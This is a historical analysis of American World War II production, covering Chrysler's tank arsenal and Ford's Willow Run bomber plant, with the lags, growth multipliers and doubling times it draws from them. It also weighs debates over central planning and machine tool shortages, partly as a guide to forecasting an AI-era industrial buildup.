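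Chrysler made tanks in a new building partly for technical reasons. A tank was far heavier and more complicated than a car, and much of the company's machinery was no use for making one. Even an early light tank, the M2A4, had 2,800 different parts and 14,000 individual pieces. But Bos and Talbot note that Chrysler also had idle space in its plants, which it preferred to keep for making cars in the future.

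Chrysler was also wary of owning a tank factory, because after the First World War its Dodge division was left with a plant for making heavy-gun parts that nobody wanted any more. So under the contract of 15 August 1940, Chrysler built and equipped the tank plant for about $20 million but did not own it. The U.S. Army describes the plant as the country's first factory for mass-producing tanks.

The original building was 1,380 feet long and 500 feet wide, or 690,000 square feet. (Bos and Talbot give 1.1 million square feet, but by Lankton's account it reached that size only after a 1942 extension.) Materials arrived in a receiving bay that ran the length of the north side. As they crossed the building through 23 parallel bays, workers machined them into parts, which others assembled into tanks in a long aisle on the south side. Overhead cranes carried the heavy pieces, and railway tracks ran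 into the building.

Most of the 1,000 or so production machines were general-purpose tools such as lathes, planers, drills and milling machines, rather than the specialised ones in Chrysler's car plants, and their size was more common in factories that made heavy machinery and railway equipment. Knudsen had passed over the locomotive builders for mass production. Chrysler filled a plant with machines much like theirs and arranged them for a continuous flow of work, so planning was the part of car manufacturing that carried over best.

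General-purpose tools probably also helped Chrysler cope with changes in the tank's design. Workers can set up a lathe or a milling machine for a new part by changing the fixtures and cutting tools, but a machine built to make one part may be useless when the part changes. The Army replaced the first design, the 23-ton M2A1, with the 28-ton M3 before builders had broken ground on the arsenal. In July 1942 the arsenal switched to the 32-ton M4 Sherman, which had a welded hull instead of a riveted one and carried its main gun in a fully rotating turret. Chrysler retooled for the M4 without interrupting production, which Nelson called "the most amazing production job" he had ever seen. The company then had to make seven models of the M4, with several different engines.

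Converted car plants contributed a great deal, but mostly out of public view. During the war Chrysler converted 12 Dodge, DeSoto and Plymouth factories to make tank parts and subassemblies (sections put together before final assembly). Lankton thinks these factories may have doubled the arsenal's capacity. Outside firms also supplied parts, and in time the arsenal became mainly a final assembly plant with more than 700 suppliers. Its tanks were therefore the product of a new plant only in the last stage of the work.

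High output also did not mean that the Army had the best tanks. Bos and Talbot describe the M3 as seriously flawed and the Sherman as no match for German armour. They note that the heavier M26 Pershing took so long to develop that it saw little action.

### Ford's plan for a bomber an hour

Ford tried to use much more of the car industry's method at Willow Run, its bomber plant near Ypsilanti, Michigan. In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps wanted more B-24s, a four-engined bomber, than the plane's designer, Consolidated Aircraft, could make, so it formed a pool of companies to build them. Ford's initial assignment was to make 100 kits of B-24 parts a month, half for Consolidated to assemble at Fort Worth and half for Douglas Aircraft to assemble at Tulsa. In 1941 the government raised Ford's target to 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month.

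Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, went to Consolidated's plant in San Diego to see how it built the plane. Strategos' *Willow Run*, which reprints the account from Sorensen's memoirs, dates the visit to January 1940. The Air Corps had not yet formed the pool then, so the visit must have been later, probably in January 1941. Sorensen saw workers fitting each aircraft together individually. They did the final assembly outdoors on a steel frame, which the heat distorted so much that no two planes came out alike without adjustment. The Air Corps wanted Ford to supply wing sections, but Sorensen realised that if Ford made them to identical measurements, as it made car parts, they would not fit.

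Sorensen therefore proposed that Ford build the whole aircraft. That night in his hotel room, he divided the B-24 into its main units and estimated the operations, time and floor space each would need. Workers would build the units separately and deliver them in sequence to an assembly line. By morning he had sketched a factory a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. He thought it could produce a bomber every hour, while the existing method produced about one a day. Ford's engineers later divided the aircraft into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies, according to the museum collection *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

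Sorensen later wrote that the plant "came through on schedule", but the official history contradicts this. Its strongest criticism of Ford is how long the company took to reach mass production.

One difficulty was finding enough workers. The government wanted new war plants away from the coasts, and manufacturers objected that the skilled labour was elsewhere. "We can't move Detroit," Knudsen told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant was only about 30 miles from Detroit, but there was too little housing nearby for its workforce, and many employees had long commutes. The draft was also taking young men. Ford hired many people who were new to factory work, and trained riveters and other specialists in classrooms. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, the plant employed more than 15,000 women at its peak, about 35 percent of the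 staff, which implies a total of roughly 43,000.

The pool partly protected the government from Ford's delays. According to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*, Consolidated sent kits from San Diego to Fort Worth and Tulsa while production at Ford's Willow Run plant was still delayed. The new assembly plants could start work without waiting for Ford, though supplying the kits took up capacity at San Diego.

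Truman visited Willow Run and was unmoved when Edsel Ford, the company's president, blamed the government's design changes. In September 1943 the Materiel Command, the Army Air Forces' procurement branch, lost hope that Ford would meet its schedules and seriously suggested that the government take over management of the plant. Officials decided against it, and the War Department instead put strong pressure on Ford, which the official historians thought had some effect.

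Ford had delivered 1,315 complete bombers by the end of 1943. It delivered another 5,476 in 1944 and 1945, and 1,893 kits over the whole period. In its best month, August 1944, Willow Run completed 428 bombers, or about 14 a day, so it reached Sorensen's rate of one an hour only if the working day is counted as about 14 hours. Even so, Willow Run produced a greater weight of airframes in 1944 than any other American plant, and its output in its best month was half that of the entire German aircraft industry in the industry's best month.

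### Fixed tools and a changing design

Ford's method depended on hard tooling, which means dies, presses and fixtures made for one part. These tools take a lot of work to make but save work on every part afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker needs 12 hours to shape a wing panel by hand and two hours with a die, and that the die takes 2,000 hours to make. The die saves ten hours a panel, so Ford recovers the time spent making it after 200 panels. If the Army changes the panel after 150, Ford has lost time by making the die and now needs a new one. Carmakers rarely had this problem, because they could keep a model unchanged for a year or more and sell it in very large numbers.

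The B-24 changed constantly. Wanek, drawing on the historian Charles Hyde, reports that 372 changes to the initial design cost Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. A change to the gun turret in the nose in 1943 took another 53,456 engineering hours and 208,271 retooling hours. (Wanek also has Ford dealing with 900 design changes to the B-29. That must be a mistake, at least about the company or the plane, because Ford's bomber was the B-24.)

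According to *The Production Record*, Consolidated needed 24,800 hours of labour to build one B-24 airframe at San Diego in January 1943. At that rate, the first 372 changes took about as much labour as building 14 airframes, and the turret change as much as 11. Ford eventually built thousands of bombers, so direct labour cannot have been the main problem with the changes. Delay was probably a bigger problem, since an assembly line could not finish a bomber until the new tools for its nose section were ready, and only skilled engineers and toolmakers could do the retooling.

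The Air Corps found that it could not solve the problem by freezing its aircraft designs. Manufacturers had asked for this in 1940, and the Air Corps had seriously considered building its expansion around a few fixed models. But crews in different parts of the world needed different equipment, such as protection against desert sand or arctic cold, and combat kept showing where a plane needed more armour, guns or fuel.

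Ford and the Army Air Forces instead tried to control when the changes took place. Ford built the bombers in blocks, making a set number to the existing design even if the Army already wanted something different. Meanwhile, it prepared tools for the next version, and it introduced changes as a group at the start of the next block. This kept the line moving, but some bombers were out of date when they left the factory.

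The Army Air Forces used modification centres, where mechanics altered new aircraft before they went to combat units. It opened the first at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and 28 operated at one time or another. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, about as many as Willow Run. Mass production had therefore moved some of the skilled fitting work out of the factory without eliminating it. Figures for output per worker at the aircraft plants overstate the gain from mass production because they leave out this later work.

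A company that had agreed to a fixed price could lose money whenever the Army changed the design. When costs were uncertain, the War Department often used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which repaid all approved expenses and added a set fee. Critics said these contracts encouraged waste, but the contracts let companies start retooling without first negotiating a price, and the department could later renegotiate to recover excessive profits.

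Some aircraft manufacturers thought they could have matched Willow Run's output sooner and more cheaply. They were Ford's competitors, but they had some evidence. Consolidated, without a mile-long factory, cut the labour needed for a B-24 at San Diego from 24,800 hours to 14,500 during 1943. The official historians nevertheless concluded that the Army Air Forces had been right to pay for Ford's experiment, because the existing aircraft industry was too small to do the work alone. Aircraft companies were already acutely short of managers and engineers, so the government could have given Consolidated another building but not the experienced staff to run it.

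### Engineers, suppliers and shared patents

Knudsen had valued the carmakers' engineers from the start. He expected large companies to solve the production problems of a new weapon and then pass the finished designs to smaller firms. Wanek thinks that Knudsen was largely right, and that Ford and General Motors solved problems that the military's own design teams could not.

The carmakers also had a lot to learn. Time's *Production Fact Fancy*, an article from the early months of the programme, described how Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney's aircraft engine. Ford broke ground for the plant before it had a contract, and it adopted most of Pratt & Whitney's methods and added some quicker ones of its own. Pratt & Whitney sent experienced people to Detroit "both to teach and to learn". At Willow Run, Ford needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first asked for.

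Carmakers also benefited from their suppliers. They were used to buying thousands of parts from other firms and having them arrive when the assembly line needed them. By July 1943, more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the car industry's war contracts, many of them small firms making components. A search for a modern equivalent of wartime Detroit should therefore consider which companies have spare engineers and suppliers, as well as floor space.

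In 1940 the car companies set up the Automotive Committee for Air Defense to survey what their plants could contribute to the bomber programme. After Pearl Harbor they cooperated more closely through a broader body, the Automotive Council for War Production. Its members licensed patents to one another and shared manufacturing methods that they had previously kept secret. This helped smaller firms in particular, since a company could make an unfamiliar part without first working out the method or negotiating for a patent.

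Wanek attributes this openness to the executives' commitment to the war. The halt in car production must have helped as well, because the companies were no longer competing for car buyers and had much less to lose by sharing secrets. Wanek's account of the council relies on a history published by the carmakers' trade association, which had good reason to present its members as public-spirited, so the account may make the cooperation sound smoother than it was.

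The council also gave the Army a single body to deal with. In August 1942 the Army's head of ordnance, General Levin Campbell, met its members in Detroit to plan the Tank-Automotive Center, an office that would work out how many vehicles and spare parts the Army needed and buy them. The Army put the office in downtown Detroit under Alfred Glancy, a former vice president of General Motors. Its staff grew from about 640 to more than 4,500 by the end of the war. Bos and Talbot report that communication was poor, that the office was repeatedly reorganised, and that some people questioned how close the Army and the companies had become.

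Aircraft makers remained suspicious of Detroit. In May 1942 James Kindleberger, the president of North American Aviation, called the car industry a "bottleneck" in the supply of airframe parts. That month Frederick Rentschler, the chairman of Pratt & Whitney's parent company, was proud of bringing the carmakers into engine production but admitted that they might try to "swallow up" the aviation industry after the war. These complaints declined as the car companies' output grew. By 1944 the aircraft makers were proposing to take subcontracted work back into their own plants. The carmakers had little reason to object, as they had apparently been thinking about the post-war market since 1943.

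## How long was it from decision to output?

Ford delivered the first complete bomber from Willow Run in September 1942, about a year and a half after the contract, and had its best month in August 1944, about three and a half years after the contract. A forecaster could quote either interval as the time a car company needed to make bombers. The length of the lag depends on when it starts and whether it ends at the first unit, steady production or the peak.

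Steady production is harder to date than any other end point. The official historians of the Army Air Forces used the month a factory reached "full operation" and, for a new model of aircraft, the month the services accepted the 500th plane. Peak production is easy to date, but it can mislead, because output may have peaked only because the government stopped asking for more.

### Three starting dates

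Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes on 16 May 1940 was the nearest thing to a single national decision on aircraft. By 20 August, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the War Department had signed contracts for only 343 combat aircraft in 100 days, while manufacturers waited for Congress to settle their profits and taxes. *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the same history, reports that the Air Corps had contracts for 18,641 planes by 30 October. Orders on the scale of the new programme therefore came about five and a half months after the speech.

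A plant's contract date is a better starting point for judging how fast a company worked, because it excludes that delay. Counting from Pearl Harbor excludes far more time and gives the shortest lags. The table below shows the lags to the same events from all three dates.

| Event | Date | Months from 16 May 1940 | Months from the contract or order | Months from Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
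| Detroit Tank Arsenal complete | April 1941 | 11 | 8 | 8 months before |
| Detroit Tank Arsenal fully operating | early 1942 | about 21 | about 18 | about 2 |
| Car industry 95 percent on defence work | July 1942 | 26 | 6 | 7 |
| 50,000th military aircraft since July 1940 | about August 1942 | 27 | – | 8 |
| Willow Run's first complete bomber | September 1942 | 28 | 18 or 19 | 9 |
| Peak month for all military aircraft | March 1944 | 46 | – | 27 |
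| Willow Run's peak month | August 1944 | 51 | 41 or 42 | 32 |

According to Wanek, Chrysler signed its contract for the tank arsenal in August 1940, construction began in September, and the plant was complete the following April. Counting from Pearl Harbor, the arsenal seems to have taken about two months to reach full operation, but Chrysler's engineers had been planning it since the summer of 1940.

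The contract date for Willow Run is less certain. History of War dates the contracts for all the new B-24 factories to February and March 1941, but the official history gives those months only for four other bomber plants. An error of a month or two would make little difference to the 41-month lag.

Counting from Pearl Harbor understates how long it took to expand aircraft production. According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, none of the new combat-aircraft plants the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane by the day of the attack, and none would reach full production before 1943. During America's first year in the war, production depended on older plants that manufacturers had spent two years enlarging. A forecaster who counts from December 1941 includes the output of that extra capacity but not the time it took to build.

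Even May 1940 is a late starting date in one respect, because Britain and France had been ordering American aircraft since 1938. By the end of June 1940 they had committed $72 million to enlarging the factories and speeding up production. Floor space in American airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 13.1 million a year later. The official historians think the foreign orders may have brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year. Without them, the peak might have come closer to 58 months after Roosevelt's speech, rather than 46.

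Which wartime starting date best fits an AI buildup depends on what companies are already doing. A government that took over a construction boom already under way, such as the present one in data centres, would inherit half-finished capacity, as the US government did in December 1941. May 1940 is the fairer comparison for a product that companies hardly make yet.

### When did the country make 50,000 planes?

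The official history describes Roosevelt's target of 50,000 planes as the size of a force in one chapter and as a year's production in another. The country reached the target by either measure in the summer of 1942. American factories made 3,807 military aircraft in the second half of 1940 and 19,433 in 1941. *The Production Record* gives annual production rates of 29,000 in December 1941 and 65,000 in December 1942. If output rose evenly between those months, it passed a rate of 50,000 a year in about July, and factories built the 50,000th plane since July 1940 in August.

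Knudsen warned in the spring of 1940 that 50,000 planes would take two and a half years. They took about three months less, making his estimate one of the better forecasts of the period.

Official planners were roughly right about how many military aircraft industry would make by April 1942, but they expected far too many in the first nine months. In July 1940 American and British officials agreed on a tentative plan for 12,899 aircraft by 1 April 1941, and industry made 6,933, or 54 percent. The plan also called for 33,467 by 1 April 1942. Even if output had stayed at its December 1941 rate for the next three months, industry would have made about 30,500 by then, or 91 percent.

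These totals also include many planes that were no use in combat, such as trainers, which made up 48 percent of the aircraft produced in 1941. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that at the end of March 1941, ten months after Roosevelt's speech, the Air Corps' main striking force had 543 combat aircraft, of which it considered only 38 modern enough to fight. Britain had first claim on many of the newest models, so these numbers understate what the factories could produce. But a government that measured progress by usable weapons would have seen very little after the first year.

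Wanek's 95 percent figure for the car industry in July 1942 measures what companies were working on, not what they had delivered. Ford's work at Willow Run would have counted as defence work that July, two months before the plant delivered a complete bomber. The industry had also started war work well before the order. It already had a munitions programme of about $4 billion at the time of Pearl Harbor, and the total reached $15 billion by June 1942. Six months is a fair estimate of how long the car industry took to give up civilian production once it had war contracts, but not of how long it took to make a new weapon in quantity.

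### New plants, enlarged plants and converted ones

The best general evidence on lags is the Army Air Forces' internal study of the plants it sponsored, which is summarised in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

| What the company did | Average months to full operation |
|---|---|
| Built a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switched a working aircraft plant to a different type of plane | 28 |
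| Built a new engine plant | 23 |
| Converted a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expanded a plant already making the product | about 21 |

A new assembly plant took 18 months on average from the start of construction to produce its first acceptable aircraft, and another 13 to reach full operation. The slowest plants took three and a half years in all, and fighter plants were quicker than bomber plants. Changing a factory to a different plane took 28 months, but that figure overstates the lost production because the factory usually kept making the old type while it prepared for the new one.

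Companies took about as long to convert a car-engine factory to aircraft engines as to build a new aircraft-engine plant, because the special machinery took about as long to make as the building took to construct. The official historians say that companies could usually convert a factory faster than they could build one, so engines may have been an exception. They were an important exception because engines were the car industry's largest contribution to the aircraft programme.

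Companies signed the contracts for the four inland bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha in February and March 1941. In December 1942, 21 or 22 months later, General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, told his staff that the plants were working at 20 percent of capacity or less. They were not due to reach full operation until late 1943.

The official historians judge that the work of providing factory capacity was almost complete before the United States had been at war for a year. Monthly aircraft output peaked about 15 months later, so a forecast that counts only the time until the factories are ready will miss more than a year of the lag between decision and peak output.

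### Did the car companies get there faster?

A Harvard study led by Tom Lilley, *Problems of accelerating aircraft production during World War II* (1946), looked at why some manufacturers expanded faster than others. It compared companies by the weight of airframes and the horsepower of engines they produced. *The Production Record* relies heavily on this study. Lilley thought one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion was the time aircraft companies needed to build up their management.

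The official history also uses the study for a table that tracks twelve combat aircraft from the start of design to the 500th plane. The B-17 took seven and three-quarter years, but the Air Corps had ordered it only in small batches until June 1940. The other six models that designers began before 1939 took four and a quarter years on average. The five they began later averaged three years, about 15 months less.

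Ten of the twelve models have exact dates for both the first production aircraft and the 500th. The interval between the two ranged from six to 19 months and averaged about 13. It was no shorter for the later designs than for the earlier ones, so the 15 months that manufacturers saved came almost entirely from design, testing and preparation for production. The comparison is limited because each group has only five planes, and nearly all of them went into quantity production during the emergency. Even so, it gives little reason to think that companies got much faster at raising output once they had started.

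Designers had begun eight of the twelve aircraft in the table before May 1940, so the choice of starting date matters. The lags in aircraft production would have been longer if the country had also needed to design those aircraft after Roosevelt's speech.

For complete aircraft, the evidence does not favour the car companies. The official historians judged that Ford was late at Willow Run, relying partly on Lilley. Ford and Consolidated both built the B-24, so they can be compared directly. Consolidated's first production model dates from June 1941, and the services accepted the 500th B-24 in June 1942, three months before Ford delivered a complete one. Consolidated had a large head start because it had designed the plane.

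Most of Ford's delay came after it delivered its first aircraft. It took 18 or 19 months from contract to first delivery, close to the average for a new assembly plant. At the average pace, Willow Run would have reached full operation in September or October 1943, but that September the Materiel Command suggested taking over its management. Ford delivered 1,315 complete bombers in the 16 months to the end of 1943, or about 82 a month against a target of 200. Over the next 18 months it averaged 304 a month.

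The car companies did more to increase the total number of aircraft engines than to get them made sooner. Of the two main American designers, Wright preferred to build branch plants under its own control, while Pratt & Whitney licensed its engines to other companies, most of them carmakers. Wright produced more horsepower from 1938 to 1941, but Pratt & Whitney and its licensees were well ahead for the rest of the war. Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and Nash-Kelvinator made about 209,000 engines under licence from Pratt & Whitney, which made 130,000 itself. Expanding the existing makers would have been the best way to get the first few thousand engines quickly, but the government needed the car companies to reach the output of 1943 and 1944.

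Established manufacturers also built most of the airframes. Twelve greatly enlarged prewar plants produced more than half of the country's airframe weight from 1940 to 1944. New assembly plants produced a little over 35 percent, most of it necessarily in the last two years.

### Output year by year

Production grew unevenly from year to year. In the table below, the number in brackets is the annual multiplier, which is that year's output divided by the previous year's. The aircraft figures come from *The Production Record* and the tank figures from Wanek.

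| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Heavy bombers | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 24.6 | 61 | 331 |
| 1941 | 19,433 (3.2) | 90.5 (3.7) | 313 (5.1) | 4,052 (12.2) |
| 1942 | 47,836 (2.5) | 314.8 (3.5) | 2,576 (8.2) | 24,997 (6.2) |
| 1943 | 85,898 (1.8) | 758.8 (2.4) | 9,485 (3.7) | 29,497 (1.2) |
| 1944 | 96,318 (1.1) | 1,101.1 (1.5) | 16,045 (1.7) | – |

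The number of aircraft produced grew fastest in percentage terms in 1941, before the country was at war, but the largest absolute increase came in 1943, when factories made 38,000 more planes than the year before. Heavy bomber production grew fastest in 1942. Total weight measures the industry's work better than the number of planes, because the average American aircraft roughly tripled in weight between 1941 and 1944. In 1944, production grew 45 percent by weight but only 12 percent by number of planes.

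These multipliers depend heavily on where a country starts. From 1940 to 1944, output of military aircraft rose almost 16-fold in the United States, about sixfold in Japan, less than fourfold in Germany and less than twofold in Britain. But Britain had made 15,049 aircraft in 1940 and Germany 10,826, so both had already completed much of the expansion that the United States had yet to make.

Reducing such a series to one average growth rate can mislead, as tank production shows. Output rose 89-fold from 1940 to 1943, an average of about 4.47-fold a year. Applying that average to the 331 tanks made in 1940 would predict about 1,480 for 1941 and 6,600 for 1942, but factories made 4,052 and 24,997. The forecast would be right for 1943, because the average was calculated to fit that year, and would then give about 132,000 tanks for 1944.

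Tank production peaked at roughly half of what the factories could have made, because the Army did not want more tanks. By 1943, Wanek reports, the 16 plants of the car and locomotive industries could make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000. The War Department was already cutting its orders, and four of the plants closed by the end of the year. Aircraft output followed a similar course, reaching 9,113 planes in March 1944, an annual rate of almost 110,000, and then falling as the services reduced their programmes. The time industry took to reach peak output therefore shows how quickly it met wartime demand, but not how long it would have taken to reach its limit.

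### Multipliers and doubling times

Epoch AI uses averages of this kind in its April 2026 study of robot production. For each historical case, it compares the annual multiplier before and after a sudden rise in demand.

A doubling time is often easier to picture than a multiplier. If output grows by a factor of *m* each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *m* months, where ln is the natural logarithm. After the shock, American tank output grew by a factor of 4.47 each year, so it doubled about every five and a half months. The table below applies the formula to Epoch AI's four cases from the Second World War.

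| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8.1 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 8.8 months | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 12.9 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | no growth | 5.4 months |

Epoch AI divides the later multiplier by the earlier one and concludes that in the most comparable cases a demand shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The factor was 2.2 for fighters and 1.7 for American tanks. The two cases differ more in doubling times. Fighter production went from doubling every three years to every eight months, while tank production was already doubling in less than nine months before the shock. Tank growth before the shock means little, because it started from almost nothing.

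Synthetic rubber is the clearest case of an industry that the government had to create. Epoch AI reports that it took four years to build from near zero, even with massive government funding and wartime urgency. Its multiplier of 4.65 is the highest in the table, but growth at that rate for four years would have raised output more than 460-fold, which is possible only from a tiny starting output. For a product that barely exists, the four-year build time is a more useful guide than the multiplier.

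The tank multiplier also depends on the choice of base year. Epoch AI's 4.47 matches the average annual growth from 331 tanks in 1940 to 29,497 in 1943. But the series behind Wanek's figures begins in July 1940, so 331 seems to cover only half a year. Doubling it to 662 to estimate the full year would lower the average multiplier to 3.5 and lengthen the doubling time to 6.6 months. That probably overcorrects, because Gropman gives only 309 tanks for all of 1940, which suggests that factories made very few in the first half.

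Starting from 1941, when the first large tank plants were coming into use, has a bigger effect. From 1941 to 1943, tank production grew by an average factor of 2.7 a year, doubling every 8.4 months instead of every 5.6. Fighter production is less sensitive to the starting year. The official fighter figures, which also begin in July 1940, give an average factor of 2.7 a year from 1940 to 1943, close to Epoch AI's 2.8. From 1941 to 1943 the average is 2.3, and the doubling time rises from about eight months to about ten. From 1941 to 1944 it is eleven and a half months.

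## What set the pace of wartime production?

American munitions output peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. Most histories blame the slow start on weak administration and credit the War Production Board and the Controlled Materials Plan with fixing it. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) argues that the plan came too late to explain the rise in output, and that the delay may simply have been the time needed to build factories. If so, a more resolute government could have saved less time than most histories imply.

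### The case for central control

In the standard account, output lagged until the War Production Board gained real power over industry and the Controlled Materials Plan matched metal supplies to the weapons programme. Wanek broadly accepts this sequence for the car industry. Gropman thinks that better management would have produced more munitions sooner, and puts much of the blame on Roosevelt for not fully supporting Donald Nelson, the board's chairman.

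Eliot Janeway's history *The Struggle for Survival* (1951) did most to make the plan famous. Janeway noted that the country made a little over $30 billion of munitions in 1942 and almost $60 billion in 1943, and credited the plan with the increase. The Army's official history of economic mobilization compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Rockoff, an economic historian, held much the same view in 1984 but later changed his mind.

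### Output month by month

Janeway's argument rests on annual totals. At constant prices, the WPB's measure of munitions output was 1.78 times as high in 1943 as in 1942. But the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, so it cannot have caused growth in the first half of that year.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the War Production Board's monthly index, which values weapons at fixed prices. It shows that munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak by July 1943. Simon Kuznets's separate quarterly estimates, which allow for inefficiency in the new war industries, show war output rising by only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

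Landon-Lane and Rockoff also ran statistical tests to find the months when growth changed most clearly. Growth accelerated in January 1942 for every class of munitions except combat and motor vehicles, which included trucks that the Army could take straight from civilian production lines. For most classes, growth slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition accelerated between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan was in operation.

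The metals were no longer very scarce by then either. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and each then fell because customers ordered less. In the third quarter of 1943, government agencies passed on to their contractors only 93 percent of the carbon steel the WPB had allotted them. Some agencies may have been holding steel in reserve, but they would hardly have left so much unassigned if they had been desperate for it.

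The plan was also narrower than its reputation suggests. It replaced the Production Requirements Plan, which had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the change as a retreat from detailed planning. Even the aircraft programme, the largest of all, did not follow the plan properly at first. The office in Dayton, Ohio, that distributed aluminium to aircraft makers overstated its needs, and it did not cut production schedules when it received less than it had asked for. Its stated needs matched production only after two quarters.

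Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that companies changed their behaviour as soon as the WPB announced the plan in November 1942, as its supporters could argue. Several earlier schemes had failed, so manufacturers had little reason to trust a new one. *Business Week* put the word "final" in quotation marks when it reported the plan. A company that did expect strict rationing eight months later would also have had a reason to hoard steel until then.

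The plan may still have helped a little. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compared monthly growth before and after it began, adjusting for the number of unemployed workers. The estimated effect was positive for every class of munitions except aircraft, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. At the Maritime Commission's shipyards, which used a great deal of carbon steel, output per labour hour rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. The plan could have contributed at most that 12 percent, and long production runs of the same ships probably explain most of the gain.

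### Time to build and the gold rush

If better rationing did not cause the surge, the obvious alternative explanation is the factories begun in 1940 and 1941. Landon-Lane and Rockoff offer this explanation more tentatively than their criticism of the plan, and they do not test it by measuring how long individual plants took to build. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, supports it with the finding that usable floor space increased about nine months after spending on buildings. A company then had to install tools, train workers and solve production problems.

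At the Army Air Forces' average of 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, an assembly plant begun in April 1941 would have reached full operation in November 1943, when total munitions output peaked. The match is partly luck, because other weapons had different lags and aircraft output kept rising until March 1944. But a lag this long is enough to explain why output was still climbing in 1943, even if there was no administrative failure in 1942.

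Construction time explains how long the country waited for factories once it began building them, but not why it began so late. If orders had come earlier, the factories would have been ready earlier. Some existing plants also stayed out of war work in 1941 because carmakers were reluctant to give up civilian sales and the government was reluctant to force them. A more resolute government could therefore have increased production some months earlier, though it would still have had to wait for its bomber plants to be built.

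Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849. The government offered good prices for weapons, and companies and workers rushed in, causing much confusion and overcrowding. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942. When the chemical company DuPont started a large explosives project at Charleston, Indiana, the town's population grew from 800 to 15,000. As in California, some of the biggest winners were outsiders, such as Henry Kaiser, who moved into shipbuilding, magnesium, steel and aircraft.

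The gold rush comparison explains why the economy could respond without detailed instructions from Washington, but it understates the government's role. The aluminium producer Alcoa had been slow to expand before the war, despite criticism. It tripled production between 1941 and 1943, after the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), the federal body that paid for war plants and leased them to companies, offered it contracts with substantial profits and little risk. Prospectors in 1849, by contrast, risked their own money. Landon-Lane and Rockoff acknowledge that federal finance created and sustained the boom of 1942. The carmakers fit their explanation less well, because war contracts were plentiful in 1941 and the companies still kept making cars until the WPB stopped them.

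### A narrower case for planning

The monthly figures are strong evidence against Janeway's claim about one plan, but weaker evidence against central control in general. Growth accelerated in January 1942, when Roosevelt created the War Production Board and the board decided to end car production. That was also the first full month of war, when orders were rising fast and factories begun in 1940 were coming into use. The ban on cars could hardly have raised weapons output within weeks, so orders and new plants are likelier causes of the acceleration. The figures cannot show how long the growth would have lasted if car production had continued.

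Planning could also have affected which weapons the country made without changing total output. Alan Milward argued that the Navy would not have had enough steel for landing craft without the Controlled Materials Plan. A test based on total munitions, or even on all ships, would probably miss this effect. But a shortage of landing craft could have delayed an invasion no matter how many tanks and guns the country had.

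The plan may also have kept output from falling. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that once a factory has its workers, methods and suppliers, it can normally maintain a high rate as long as orders continue. Their argument is convincing for late 1943, when metals were plentiful, but less so for a year earlier, when missing parts were holding up otherwise finished tanks.

Before the new metal rationing system began, the War Production Board (WPB) and the armed services had already made their most useful correction by cutting a programme that the economy could not supply. The cut reduced demand for metal, so part of the later abundance resulted from planning. Central control deserves more credit for stopping wasteful projects and freeing civilian plants for war work than for its final method of allocating steel.

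### The machine tool bottleneck

Every new or converted factory needed machine tools, and their supply was probably the clearest physical limit on the whole programme. Gropman reports that Merrill Meigs, who surveyed the aircraft industry for the Office of Production Management, considered machine tools the most serious shortage in defence production. They were almost the only goods that the government rationed at the time of Pearl Harbor, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025).

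In 1940, about 200 firms averaging fewer than 100 employees each supplied most of the country's machine tools. That implies a total workforce of fewer than 20,000, compared with about 516,000 in the car industry. Wanek reports that many of these firms did not want to expand before the war because they feared bankruptcy if orders stopped and left them with factories they could not use. They were also reluctant to build tools for stock, since a customer might cancel.

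As orders for tools arrived from every defence industry at once, delivery times lengthened to between six and twelve months. Buyers made the delay worse by ordering late. A company usually settled its main contract for tanks or engines first and ordered the tools afterwards, often only when it needed them immediately.

Suppose, with invented dates, that a company signs a contract in January, its new building will be ready in September, and its tools take nine months to arrive. If it orders the tools in January, they arrive in October, a month after the building is finished. If it spends three months settling other details and orders them in April, they arrive the following January, and the building stands empty for four months. The late order delays production by three months, even though nobody has worked slowly.

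Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to produce aircraft engines. At the Detroit Tank Arsenal, Chrysler needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialised fixtures before it could make the M3 tank. A fixture holds a part in position while a tool cuts it, so even a standard lathe or drill could not make tank parts accurately without the right fixtures. Chrysler's Dodge plant in Chicago needed more than 7,000 machine tools to make aircraft engines, and it still had only about three quarters of them in late 1943, when national munitions output was at its peak.

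Tank makers had particular trouble getting machine tools because the Army's Ordnance Department, which bought the tanks, had lower priority than the Navy and the Air Corps. Keller, Chrysler's president, recalled after the war that the company had "never once had all of the machine tools and equipment" its schedules required.

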